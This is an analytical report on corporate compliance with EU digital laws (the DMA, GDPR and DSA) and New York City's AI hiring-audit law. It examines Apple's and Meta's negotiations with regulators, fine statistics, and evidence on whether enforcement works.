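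The non-price terms improved as well. Developers in the EU can now offer Apple's payment system alongside their own, which Apple had not allowed before, but they must keep the combination they choose for 12 months. A company that wanted to run an app store originally needed a €1 million letter of credit. It can now qualify in several ways, such as with venture funding from an established firm or an audit by a licensed accountant.

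### Meta's legal grounds for personalised ads

Meta's case started six years before the DMA applied. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. When the law took effect in May 2018, Facebook argued that personalised ads were part of the service it had promised users, so its contract with them provided that basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints immediately.

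Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta, was at first inclined to accept the contract argument. The board of EU data protection authorities overruled it, and at the end of 2022 the Irish authority rejected the argument and fined Meta €390 million. In April 2023 Meta switched to "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent if the company's interests outweigh those of the people affected.

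That lasted three months, until July 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. In 2019 the authority had forbidden Meta to combine users' data from different sources without consent. The court held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to it, and that Meta's interest in funding its service could not override users' rights in this case. That left consent as the legal basis, but the court added that people who refuse must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

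Meta ran personalised ads for five years on two legal grounds that the court later rejected. The lead regulator had found the contract argument plausible, so calling the whole period hostile compliance would be too harsh. The switch to legitimate interests looks more like a delaying tactic, because by then Meta knew how the other authorities viewed its advertising.

### Four versions of the choice

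In November 2023 Meta introduced a model known as "consent or pay", based on the court's phrase about a fee. Users could accept personalised ads or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, to see no ads.

The DMA separately requires a gatekeeper that wants to combine personal data from several services to get consent, and to offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent alternative. The Commission opened a case in March 2024 (European Commission's *Case DMA.100055* (2024)) and decided in April 2025 that Meta's "consent or pay" model did not meet this requirement. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission found that users had no option that used less of their data but was otherwise the same. The €200 million fine covered only March to November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European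 Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*.

It stopped at November 2024 because Meta had changed the choice by then. Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and let users who declined to pay choose between personalised and "less personalised" ads. Meta says the latter use 90% less data, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads* (2026). Users who chose the less personalised ads also had to sit through ad breaks.

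The order of the screens probably mattered more than the price. Users who picked the free service next saw a message that they were "all set", although the choice about data came later. In *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC considers it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that choice. BEUC had no figures from Meta to confirm this, but it is plausible given how much consent rose in the cookie-banner experiments when the first page had no "reject all" button.

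Meta made limited changes in June 2025, and the Commission warned it of possible daily fines (RTÉ). In a December statement, BEUC described the June version as "littered with behavioural techniques" (*Meta changes to 'pay-or-consent' user flow must remove all dark patterns*, 2025).

The fourth version began reaching users in January 2026. Meta removed the "all set" screen, and everyone who picks the free service must now choose between the two kinds of ads. Meta's compliance report (2026) calls this a "dimmer switch" for personalisation. The European Commission had acknowledged Meta's undertaking in December 2025, saying that Meta's social networks would offer such a choice for the first time (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025).

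BEUC accepts that the new version is better but still has objections. The first screen shows the other two options but not the less personalised one. The wording favours personalised ads, since Meta describes their benefits but warns people who choose the alternative about ad breaks and limits on their own ability to advertise. BEUC also believes that Meta carries over each user's earlier setting as the default. If so, people who never saw the choice in 2024 would find personalised ads already selected in 2026.

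The ad breaks are the hardest feature to defend. Meta can argue that less relevant ads earn less, so it must show them more forcefully to cover its costs. BEUC replies that having less data does not require interrupting anyone. It cites joint guidelines from the Commission and the data protection board, under which the alternative should not differ in performance or experience. On that reading of "equivalent", Meta's cost argument does not make the breaks lawful.

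Users can still pay to opt out of Meta's ads. At the prices in Meta's March 2026 report, someone with Facebook and Instagram on a phone would pay €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year. The first account costs €2 more on a phone than on a computer because Meta passes on Apple's and Google's app store commissions.

### How the Commission learned what it knew

Most of this bargaining took place in private. For *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, Feasey, Monti and de Streel interviewed three gatekeepers, 14 business users, two civil society groups and two regulators between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample is small, and the interviews ended before the April 2025 decisions. The research centre behind the project receives funding from gatekeepers, their business users and regulators. But interviewees with opposing interests gave many consistent answers.

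The DMA hardly provides for informal talks between the Commission and a gatekeeper, yet the interviews show that most enforcement happens through them. Before one formal decision on Apple, the two sides met more than ten times and the Commission asked for monthly reports. The Commission also sent companies long written requests for information. Because several gatekeepers face the same duties, Commission staff could compare what one company called impossible with what another had already done.

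Gatekeepers must publish a compliance report every year. Feasey and colleagues found that the first round disappointed nearly everyone, and that most gatekeepers did not follow the Commission's template in their public versions and faced no consequences. Meta's 2026 summary is 79 pages long and reproduces the advertising choice screen by screen, but its account of that choice omits how many people pick each option, a figure Meta has and the one readers would most want.

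About half of the people interviewed thought the public workshops usefully forced gatekeepers to explain themselves, but nobody thought the workshops had changed a gatekeeper's conduct much. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop* reports some tension in 2025 when Meta presented its less personalised ads. This shows that a workshop can put an objection on the record, but the company does not have to resolve it.

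Complaints from rivals, developers and consumer groups filled some of the gaps. BEUC tested Meta's screens itself and gave its findings to the Commission. Smaller businesses had more to lose, and some feared retaliation from a gatekeeper they depended on. Business users were also discouraged because they seldom heard what became of their evidence, and some called the process a "black box".

Even with all these sources, the Commission had trouble determining what Meta's systems did. In May 2025, six months after the less personalised option launched, it told other regulators that Meta had largely stopped using personal data from its non-advertising services for that option, apart from some demographic and location information. But the Commission was still uncertain what effect this had in practice, according to minutes in the European Commission's *Digital Markets Act Data related obligations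 sub-group to the High-Level Group* (2025).

### The companies' case

Apple and Meta both say they could not tell what the law required. Feasey and colleagues partly support them. Gatekeepers complained that the Commission would reject a proposal without saying what it would accept. The Commission also refused to publish general guidelines on the main duties. It may have feared that a company would use early guidance against it in court, or it may have known too little at the time to give guidance safely. Some staff may not have known how to weigh one aim against another. The study concludes that this reluctance can push companies towards complying in small steps, which is what both companies did.

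A gatekeeper that is unsure of its duties can formally ask the Commission to specify what it must do, but at the time of the study none ever had. The companies may have expected a refusal, or feared that a published answer would bind them. Still, a company that badly wants to know the rule would normally ask, and Apple could likewise have asked the American judge about its 27% commission. Most business users thought the duties were clear enough, or at least that some of the gatekeepers' measures clearly did not meet them.

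Meta also says that the demands kept changing, and that it was fined even though it had talked to the Commission in good faith and launched an option that went beyond what the law requires. The complaint has some merit, because the Commission fined Meta for the first version without deciding whether the second was lawful, and later said that the breach might be continuing. ICLE's *How Will the EU DMA 'Pay or Consent' Decision Impact Meta's Business?* also criticizes the Commission for saying it was willing to disregard the economic harm it causes gatekeepers. But the fine was for the months before Meta changed anything. If a late correction cancelled the earlier breach, every gatekeeper would have a reason to delay complying until the last moment.

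Meta's strongest legal point is that the Court of Justice had mentioned a fee. But the court was interpreting the GDPR, and the DMA separately requires an equivalent alternative. Whether a paid service can be "equivalent" to a free one is an open question, which Meta has taken to the EU's courts, so Meta can at least argue that the first version complied. The court's mention of a fee is a weaker defence of the 2024 and 2025 screens, because no court had required Meta to tell users they were finished before they had seen the choice.

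Apple defends its terms mainly on grounds of security and payment for its technology. It reviews every app in its own store, and it argues that no store operator is responsible for an app downloaded from a website, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. The 2026 terms keep Notarization, a basic security check, for every app, wherever it comes from. They also bar apps from sending children under 13 to outside websites to pay, and require a parent's involvement for anyone under 18. The Commission worked with Apple on the child safety measures. These precautions are all reasonable, but the fee of €0.50 per install did not protect users from malware.

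Apple defends charging developers who sell elsewhere by saying that they still benefit from its tools and technology. *What Is the Point of the DMA?* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who argues that iPhone buyers have already paid for that technology, so Apple is charging twice. Companies often charge both sides of a market, which is not abusive in itself. Apple's price change is more awkward for its argument. It replaced a fee that would have cost the example company €2 million with one that costs €200,000 for the same technology.

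In its appeal, Apple also said the Commission had forced it to adopt confusing terms in the June 2025 price list, while developers blamed Apple for the complexity. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for the tiers.

In September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA. It argued that the law had delayed features such as iPhone Mirroring for Europeans, exposed them to scams and pornography in apps Apple had not approved, and let rivals request sensitive data such as the contents of notifications. Some of these problems are real, but they come mostly from the duties to allow other stores and to connect with rivals' products. They are a much weaker argument against letting a developer mention a lower price. In its first review of the law, in April 2026, the Commission favoured enforcement and more transparency over major changes to the text. According to Xinhua,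 it also found that some gatekeepers were taking measures to sidestep their duties.

### What people made of the 2026 outcome

The Commission welcomed Apple's August terms and said it would monitor how Apple put them into effect. Apple said the terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. Apple did not mention the €500 million fine in its announcement.

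Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, told Xinhua that the change was one of the most significant since the DMA took effect, and that ending the per-install fee could make competition between different business models fairer. Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for web apps, argued that a 5% charge on sales in other stores still gives Apple a major advantage, because a rival store has to add its own margin on top.

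The Hacker News commenter was angrier, and thought the DMA entitles developers to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. Gruber agrees that the result does little for competition, but he concludes that the Commission only ever wanted to impose bureaucracy and collect fines. However, if the Commission wanted only fines, it had no need to press for the 90% cut in what the example company would pay to leave the App Store.

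Gruber's more useful comparison is with Japan, which has a similar law and where Apple complied in December 2025 without much of a fight. Feasey and colleagues point out that Japan's competition authority had published guidelines before the deadline, while the European Commission had not. In Japan Apple charges 26% with its own payment system, 21% without it, 15% on links and 5% in other stores. European developers got roughly the same terms ten months later, after two and a half years of dispute. Clear guidelines probably helped Japan, but Japan's law also came after Europe's, when Apple already knew what a regulator would refuse.

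Opinion on Meta's version is more divided, and the Commission has taken a less firm position. In December 2025 it promised to collect evidence on how many people use the new option and its effect, and it does not appear to have ruled on the design since. Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also signed, says that the less personalised ads still rely on what people view and which ads they engage with. The groups therefore call the model "consent-consent-or-pay". They want the first screen to offer three options, including one that uses no personal data, and like BEUC they have asked for periodic penalties until Meta complies.

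Meta's statements to investors faintly suggest that it expects few users to choose less personalised ads. In October 2025, Meta (2025) warned that further changes to the less personalised option could significantly reduce its European revenue, as early as that quarter. By January, according to the open letter, it was telling shareholders that it was aligned with the Commission on the offering. Meta may only have been relieved to have an answer, but a design that made many users likely to accept the option would have cost it a lot of revenue. Figures on how many users choose the option would settle the question. The Commission could learn more from those figures if it had Meta show randomly chosen users different versions of the screen, including one with all three options side by side, much as Feasey and colleagues suggest for choice screens in general.

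## What the record of fines and delays shows

Apple's €500 million fine and Meta's €200 million fine under the DMA each equal about half a day of that company's revenue. European authorities have imposed larger fines under other laws, but they often take years to decide a case and even longer to collect the money.

### GDPR fines

European authorities had issued €7.1 billion in publicly known GDPR fines by 10 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). The survey covers the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. About €1.2 billion of the fines came in the latest year, about the same as the year before. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, issued €4.04 billion, or 57% of the total.

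Ireland also issued eight of the ten largest fines. Those eight come to about €3.7 billion, just over half of the total for all countries since 2018. Five of them, worth about €2.5 billion, were against Meta. Annual totals therefore depend heavily on when Ireland finishes its biggest cases, and are a poor measure of how strictly Europe as a whole enforced the law that year.

The overall total is also imprecise because some authorities keep their fines confidential, firms in most of the countries have won appeals, and the French figure of €1.1 billion may include fines under separate cookie rules.

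Authorities have collected far less in fines than they have imposed. In Ireland a firm does not have to pay until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal can delay payment for years. By early 2026 Ireland had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the fines it had imposed. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that TikTok is appealing a €530 million fine over transfers of personal data to China. If TikTok earned 4% a year on that money, a four-year appeal would earn it about €90 million even if it lost, before legal fees and any interest it owed.

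Companies have less to gain from appealing a European Commission fine because they must still pay it provisionally or guarantee payment during the appeal. The Commission gave Apple three months to pay its Digital Markets Act fine, for example, and required a provisional payment or a financial guarantee if Apple appealed.

Few complaints under the GDPR end in a fine. The privacy group noyb, which files many complaints and campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3% of cases did, using the authorities' own figures for 2018 to 2023. The figure is not a success rate, because some complaints are unfounded and many others end when the company does what the person asked, such as handing over a copy of their data. But a company that receives an ordinary complaint can reasonably expect not to be fined.

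### How long large GDPR cases take

noyb's complaints about Facebook's legal basis for personalised ads took 55 months, from May 2018 to the end of 2022. Ireland's inquiry into TikTok's data transfers took 43 months and its inquiry into WhatsApp's privacy notices took 33. These were among the largest and most disputed cases, so they are a poor guide to how long a small one takes.

Part of the delay comes from how the GDPR divides work among national authorities. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads the case, but must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they can't agree, the board of EU data protection authorities settles the dispute. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, then raised it to €225 million after the board intervened.

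In late 2025, the EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure that sets deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate, up to 27 months if the case is complex, and 12 months under a simplified procedure. A 27-month limit would have required the TikTok investigation to finish about 16 months sooner. But the deadlines do not cover court appeals, which are now holding up most of the unpaid money.

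### Fines under the DMA and the DSA

This table covers seven fines that the Commission issued under the two newer laws between April 2025 and July 2026.

| Firm and law | Opened | Decided | Months | Fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, DSA | 18 Dec 2023 | 5 Dec 2025 | 24 | €120m | Revenue not public |
| AliExpress, DSA | 14 Mar 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 | €550m | About 0.4% |
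| Apple (App Store links), DMA | 25 Mar 2024 | 23 Apr 2025 | 13 | €500m | 0.14% |
| Meta (advertising choice), DMA | 25 Mar 2024 | 23 Apr 2025 | 13 | €200m | 0.13% |
| Google (search results), DMA | 25 Mar 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €460m | 0.13% |
| Google (Play Store links), DMA | 25 Mar 2024 | 23 July 2026 | 28 | €430m | 0.12% |
| Temu, DSA | 31 Oct 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 | €200m | About 0.4% |

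Apple's share is its fine divided by its worldwide turnover:

€500 million ÷ €360.7 billion = 0.14%.

For Meta, ICLE puts the maximum fine, which is 10% of turnover, at €15.2 billion. Its turnover was therefore about €152 billion, and

€200 million ÷ €152 billion = 0.13%.

The Google figures use a turnover of about €356.5 billion, taken from PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, an article based on the full search decision. Google's two fines together come to 0.25% of that turnover.

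The shares for the shopping platforms are estimates based on their parent companies' revenue, about €50 billion for Temu's owner, PDD Holdings, and €128 billion for AliExpress's owner, Alibaba. Both platforms failed to properly assess the risk of illegal products on their sites, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) and *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). These fines were about three times as large a share of revenue as the DMA fines, although the DSA has the lower ceiling. X is privately owned, but if its revenue were €2.5 billion, its fine would be 4.8% of revenue, not far below the DSA's 6% limit.

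The size of DMA fines hardly seems to depend on how long the breach lasted. Apple's breach had lasted about 13 months at the time of the decision and Google's about 28, yet the Commission classed both as "medium" duration and fined the companies nearly the same share of turnover. Apple's fine comes to about €38 million per month of breach, and Google's search fine to about €16 million. Four fines are too few to establish a rule, and the Commission may have thought some breaches worse than others. But if a fine stays the same while profit from the breach grows every month, a firm has good reason to prolong the case.

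The Commission also did not link the fines to what the companies gained. In both the Apple and the Google search decisions, it said it had no duty to investigate the effects of a breach when judging its seriousness. So nobody outside the companies knows whether the fines exceeded the profits. Apple made a net gain if its restrictions on links earned it more than €38 million a month in the EU. That is a low threshold for a company whose staff had forecast that commission-free links in the United States could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

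Parts of the Commission's reasoning are also in tension. It cited Apple's size as a reason for a fine large enough to deter, then defended the fine as proportionate because it was a small part of Apple's turnover. It reduced Apple's fine because the DMA was new, and did the same for Google 15 months later. AliExpress benefited because the DSA was new, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). Newness will become harder to justify as a reason for leniency as decisions accumulate, so later fines will probably be higher.

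EU courts have accepted much larger fines in competition cases. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android agreements, about 4.4% of its parent company's revenue the year before. That share of revenue was more than 30 times the share Google paid for its search results. A court cut the fine by only 5%, to €4.125 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). But the final ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), came in July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision.

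Legislators wrote the DMA partly to avoid such long cases, and it sets the Commission a target of reaching a decision within 12 months of opening one. Apple's and Meta's cases missed that target by a month, and Google's search case missed it by 16 months. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) shows that the Google case reached preliminary findings in just under 12 months, in March 2025, and a decision 16 months later. Google told the Commission in its 2025 and 2026 compliance reports that it had made no further changes since March 2024. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining delay came from negotiation, legal drafting or American tariff threats.

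Google began testing changes to its search results before the fine. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes some of them as "substantial progress towards compliance". Foo, in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*, thought Google would probably avoid further penalties as a result. It is hard to say whether the prospect of a fine caused the changes, but Google had made none for nearly two years when a fine was further off.

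A decision doesn't end the conduct immediately either. Three months after Meta's fine, the Commission told the company that its advertising choice still needed work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026, five months after Temu's fine, the Commission accepted the company's plan to correct its failures and gave it four more months before an interim assessment. That assessment will come about 28 months after the case opened.

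### The Dutch penalties on Apple

In 2021 the Dutch competition authority, the ACM, ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems. From January 2022 Apple owed €5 million for every week it failed to comply, up to a maximum of €50 million. Apple incurred the penalty for ten weeks and reached the maximum in late March.

The €5 million weekly fine was almost certainly far more than Apple earned in commissions from Dutch dating apps, so those commissions alone don't explain why it disobeyed. To earn €5 million a week at a 30% commission, Apple would have needed those apps to sell about €16.7 million a week, or about €870 million a year. That is roughly a third of the 2021 worldwide revenue of Match Group, which owns Tinder.

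Apple was probably thinking of its other markets. Regulators in several countries were considering similar rules, and if Apple had made a generous concession to Dutch dating apps, it would have found it hard to refuse everyone else the same terms. The penalty was less than 0.1% of Apple's worldwide revenue of about €6 billion a week. A regulator that considers only the local market can therefore set a penalty much too low.

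The cap on the fines weakened Apple's incentive to comply, because an eleventh week of disobedience added nothing to the total. The ACM then considered a new order with higher penalties, and Apple revised its terms. In June 2022 the ACM accepted that dating apps could choose how to take payments. The penalties helped change the payment rules, but Apple's 27% commission still left developers little reason to use other payment methods.

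### Facebook's two orders

Facebook is the best-known technology firm to be punished by a regulator for breaking an earlier order. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of deceiving users about privacy, for instance by making public some information they had marked private. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The resulting order, final in 2012, required it to tell the truth about privacy, get consent before sharing data more widely than users' settings allowed, and pay for outside audits every two years for 20 years.

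The company paid no fine because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking an existing order. A company that settles a first offence therefore pays little.

The audits did not reveal the problems that followed. The accounting firm PwC carried them out and judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, held data on its users taken through another company's app. An auditor who checks whether a company has a privacy programme can easily miss what happens to the data.

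In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, in part by letting apps collect data about users' friends whose settings should have limited this. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time. This was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and about 3% of its total revenue since the 2012 order. A new order created a privacy committee on the company's board and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance personally.

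In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of also failing to comply fully with the new order. It alleged, too, that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Meta disputed this and went to court to stop the proceedings. Some of the alleged conduct dated from before the new order took effect, which weakens the accusation as evidence of repeat conduct. The FTC also relied on a new outside assessor, who had found more gaps in Meta's privacy programme than PwC did, which may mean that the oversight had improved.

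Meta's five large Irish fines raise a similar difficulty. They show that Meta broke several rules, but not that it kept offending after being fined, because all five concerned conduct that began before Ireland issued the first fine in September 2022. The latest, from December 2024, was for a data breach in 2018.

### Studies of whether enforcement works

After the French authority CNIL fined Google and Facebook a total of €210 million at the end of 2021, "reject" buttons spread to French websites it had not fined. That spread is some of the best evidence that enforcement works. Google introduced a "reject all" button in April 2022, first in France and then across Europe.

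Google changed its banner within four months but took more than two years to change its search results. It moved quickly on the banner even though CNIL's threatened penalty for further delay was only €100,000 a day, which is trivial for Google. It probably helped that CNIL had asked for one visible change that was easy to build and check. Losing some consent to tracking also threatened much less of Google's business than sending shoppers and travellers to rival sites.

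Websites also respond to a law before any large fine, although the effect can fade. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but sites still used fewer advertising suppliers, the group regulators were watching most closely. This fits the idea that sites expected strict enforcement and relaxed where they didn't see it. Scrutiny wasn't random, though, so advertising may have differed in other ways.

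Studies outside technology have measured spillover to unpunished firms more precisely. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, compared water pollution from American paper mills before and after their state regulators issued fines. One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two thirds the following year, and almost all the effect came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to fine. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

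Publicity can also improve compliance. The American workplace safety agency issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above and below that amount, and found that a single press release improved compliance at neighbouring workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Data protection authorities that keep their fines secret lose this benefit. The benefit may be smaller for large technology companies, however, because a paper mill or building site has many close peers, while there are only a few companies like Apple, and each already follows the others' cases closely.

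In *The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms*, Ford and colleagues (2023) studied share prices around 25 GDPR fines. Three days after the announcement, the companies' market value was on average about 1% lower than the wider market would predict. The loss was usually much greater than the fine, perhaps because investors expect lawsuits or limits on how the company uses data. But 25 cases is a small sample, and a fine often comes with other bad news about the company, which makes the effect of the fine itself hard to isolate.

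Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on the day in July 2019 when the press reported its $5 billion settlement. The company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected most of it. A share price responds only to the part of a penalty that investors did not foresee, so it is a poor measure of how much the penalty deters.

Regulators can sometimes succeed without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a DSA case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. By August it had made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The case took 105 days. TikTok had only just introduced the scheme and so had little income to lose, which makes this a much easier test of enforcement than Apple's commissions or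 Meta's advertising.

### What the statistics miss

A country may issue few fines because its firms obey the law, because its regulator detects few violations, or because its regulator detects many but completes few cases. Two countries could therefore issue the same number of fines even if one had ten times as many offenders.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that the law covers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
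| Firms breaking the law | 50 | 500 |
| Offenders the authority detects | 20 | 50 |
| Cases that end in a fine | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the number of fines in each country doubles to 20 the next year. Country A could have reached 20 either because its authority started finishing every case it detects or because twice as many firms broke the law.

An authority can estimate how common offences are by inspecting firms at random instead of waiting for complaints. The US tax authority does this with a sample of tax returns. In the example, inspecting 100 random firms would find about five offenders in Country A and 50 in Country B. Researchers can do the same for anything visible on a website by running a crawl. Dimova and colleagues' figures for Slovakia, for instance, show that its lack of cookie cases was not a sign of unusually poor compliance.

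The same inspections can measure detection. The share of randomly found offenders who were already in the authority's files should be about 40% in Country A and 10% in Country B. To find out whether an authority is just slow, outsiders need the age and outcome of every case it has opened, including those it dropped. Country B would have 40 detected offenders without a fine, and those records would show whether the authority had closed their cases or left them open.

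Random inspections are harder when the conduct happens inside a company, but surveys of staff can help a little. In a noyb survey published in 2024, 74% of more than 1,000 data protection professionals thought an authority that visited an average company would find relevant violations. People unhappy with their employer's practices may have been more likely to answer, and some of the violations they had in mind may be minor. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GDPR fines are rare because nearly everyone complies.

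The DSA record is difficult to check in this way because the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Fine totals also leave out cases still in progress and cases that end in commitments, such as Meta's case over its tools for reporting illegal content. One case still in progress concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

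Hostile compliance is especially hard to count because the Commission can fine a gatekeeper for negligence alone. It found that Apple had acted "at the very least negligently" and did not decide whether the breach was intentional. Counting DMA fines would show how often the Commission found a breach, but not how many of the firms had planned it.

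## What firms have done so far under AI laws

AI laws are too new for statistics on fines to be very informative. Most of the evidence on how firms have responded to these laws comes from what the firms have published, such as audits of hiring software, summaries of training data and safety frameworks. New York City has the longest record, because its Local Law 144 on hiring software has applied since July 2023.

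### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has made information about the audit public and given candidates certain notices. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

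An independent auditor calculates the share of each sex, race and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but doesn't require them to reach 0.8. Publication was meant to let applicants avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

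*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how the law was working a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

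Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, so that 5% is not a compliance rate. If 10% did, about 27 employers owed an audit and roughly half of them posted one. If 50% did, about 134 owed one and roughly a tenth posted one. If only the 14 employers that posted audits used a covered tool, every employer complied. The study calls this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is outside its scope.

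The city's rules make the problem worse because whether they cover a tool depends on how the employer uses it. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and the CV 20%, so it needs an audit. The other gives each a third, so it doesn't need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule a recruiter, though applicants would notice no difference between the two companies.

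Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well use no such software, and others may have read the rules narrowly. An outsider can't check without seeing how each employer weighs the software's score.

An employer that reduced a score's official weight to escape the audit would have a serious argument that the law's wording didn't require one, but its applicants would lose the information the law promised them. The argument would be weaker if recruiters still followed the score, because the rule depends on actual use. The survey doesn't show that any employer avoided the audit this way. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. Withdrawing the tools protects applicants for those jobs from any bias in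 them.

### Audits that employers kept to themselves

The best evidence that firms knew about the law comes from cases where they hardly complied at all. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. These clients knew about the law and had no obvious argument that an unpublished audit satisfied it, so their conduct was a concealed breach.

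*Null Compliance* suggests that employers may break Local Law 144 because publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawyer might advise that breaking the law is the smaller risk. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, although the law doesn't say whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. If the chance of a fine were 1%, the expected cost would be about $5,500.

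The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fail the 0.8 test. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York. The auditors' accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but both they and the ratios fit the explanation.

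Other firms did more than the law required. Within a month of the law taking effect, five software vendors had posted audits, although it binds employers, not vendors. Vendors have a commercial reason to do so, since a good audit helps sell software. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. A cautious employer may prefer an unnecessary audit to a dispute with the city. Voluntary audits make compliance even harder to measure, because some of the 18 employers may not have been required to post one.

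Even the published documents were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Some employers put the information in the footer of their website, and others put it in a list of frequently asked questions or a drop-down menu. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. The study has no evidence of why employers put their audits where they did. Many may just have added them to an already cluttered page of legal notices, but an employer that deliberately buried its audit would be doing much the same as a data broker that hides its deletion page from search engines.

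The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, gave employers little reason to worry. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

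The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. The department had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all 32 had already published an audit. Even from a perfect review, the city could not have learned anything about employers that had not published one.

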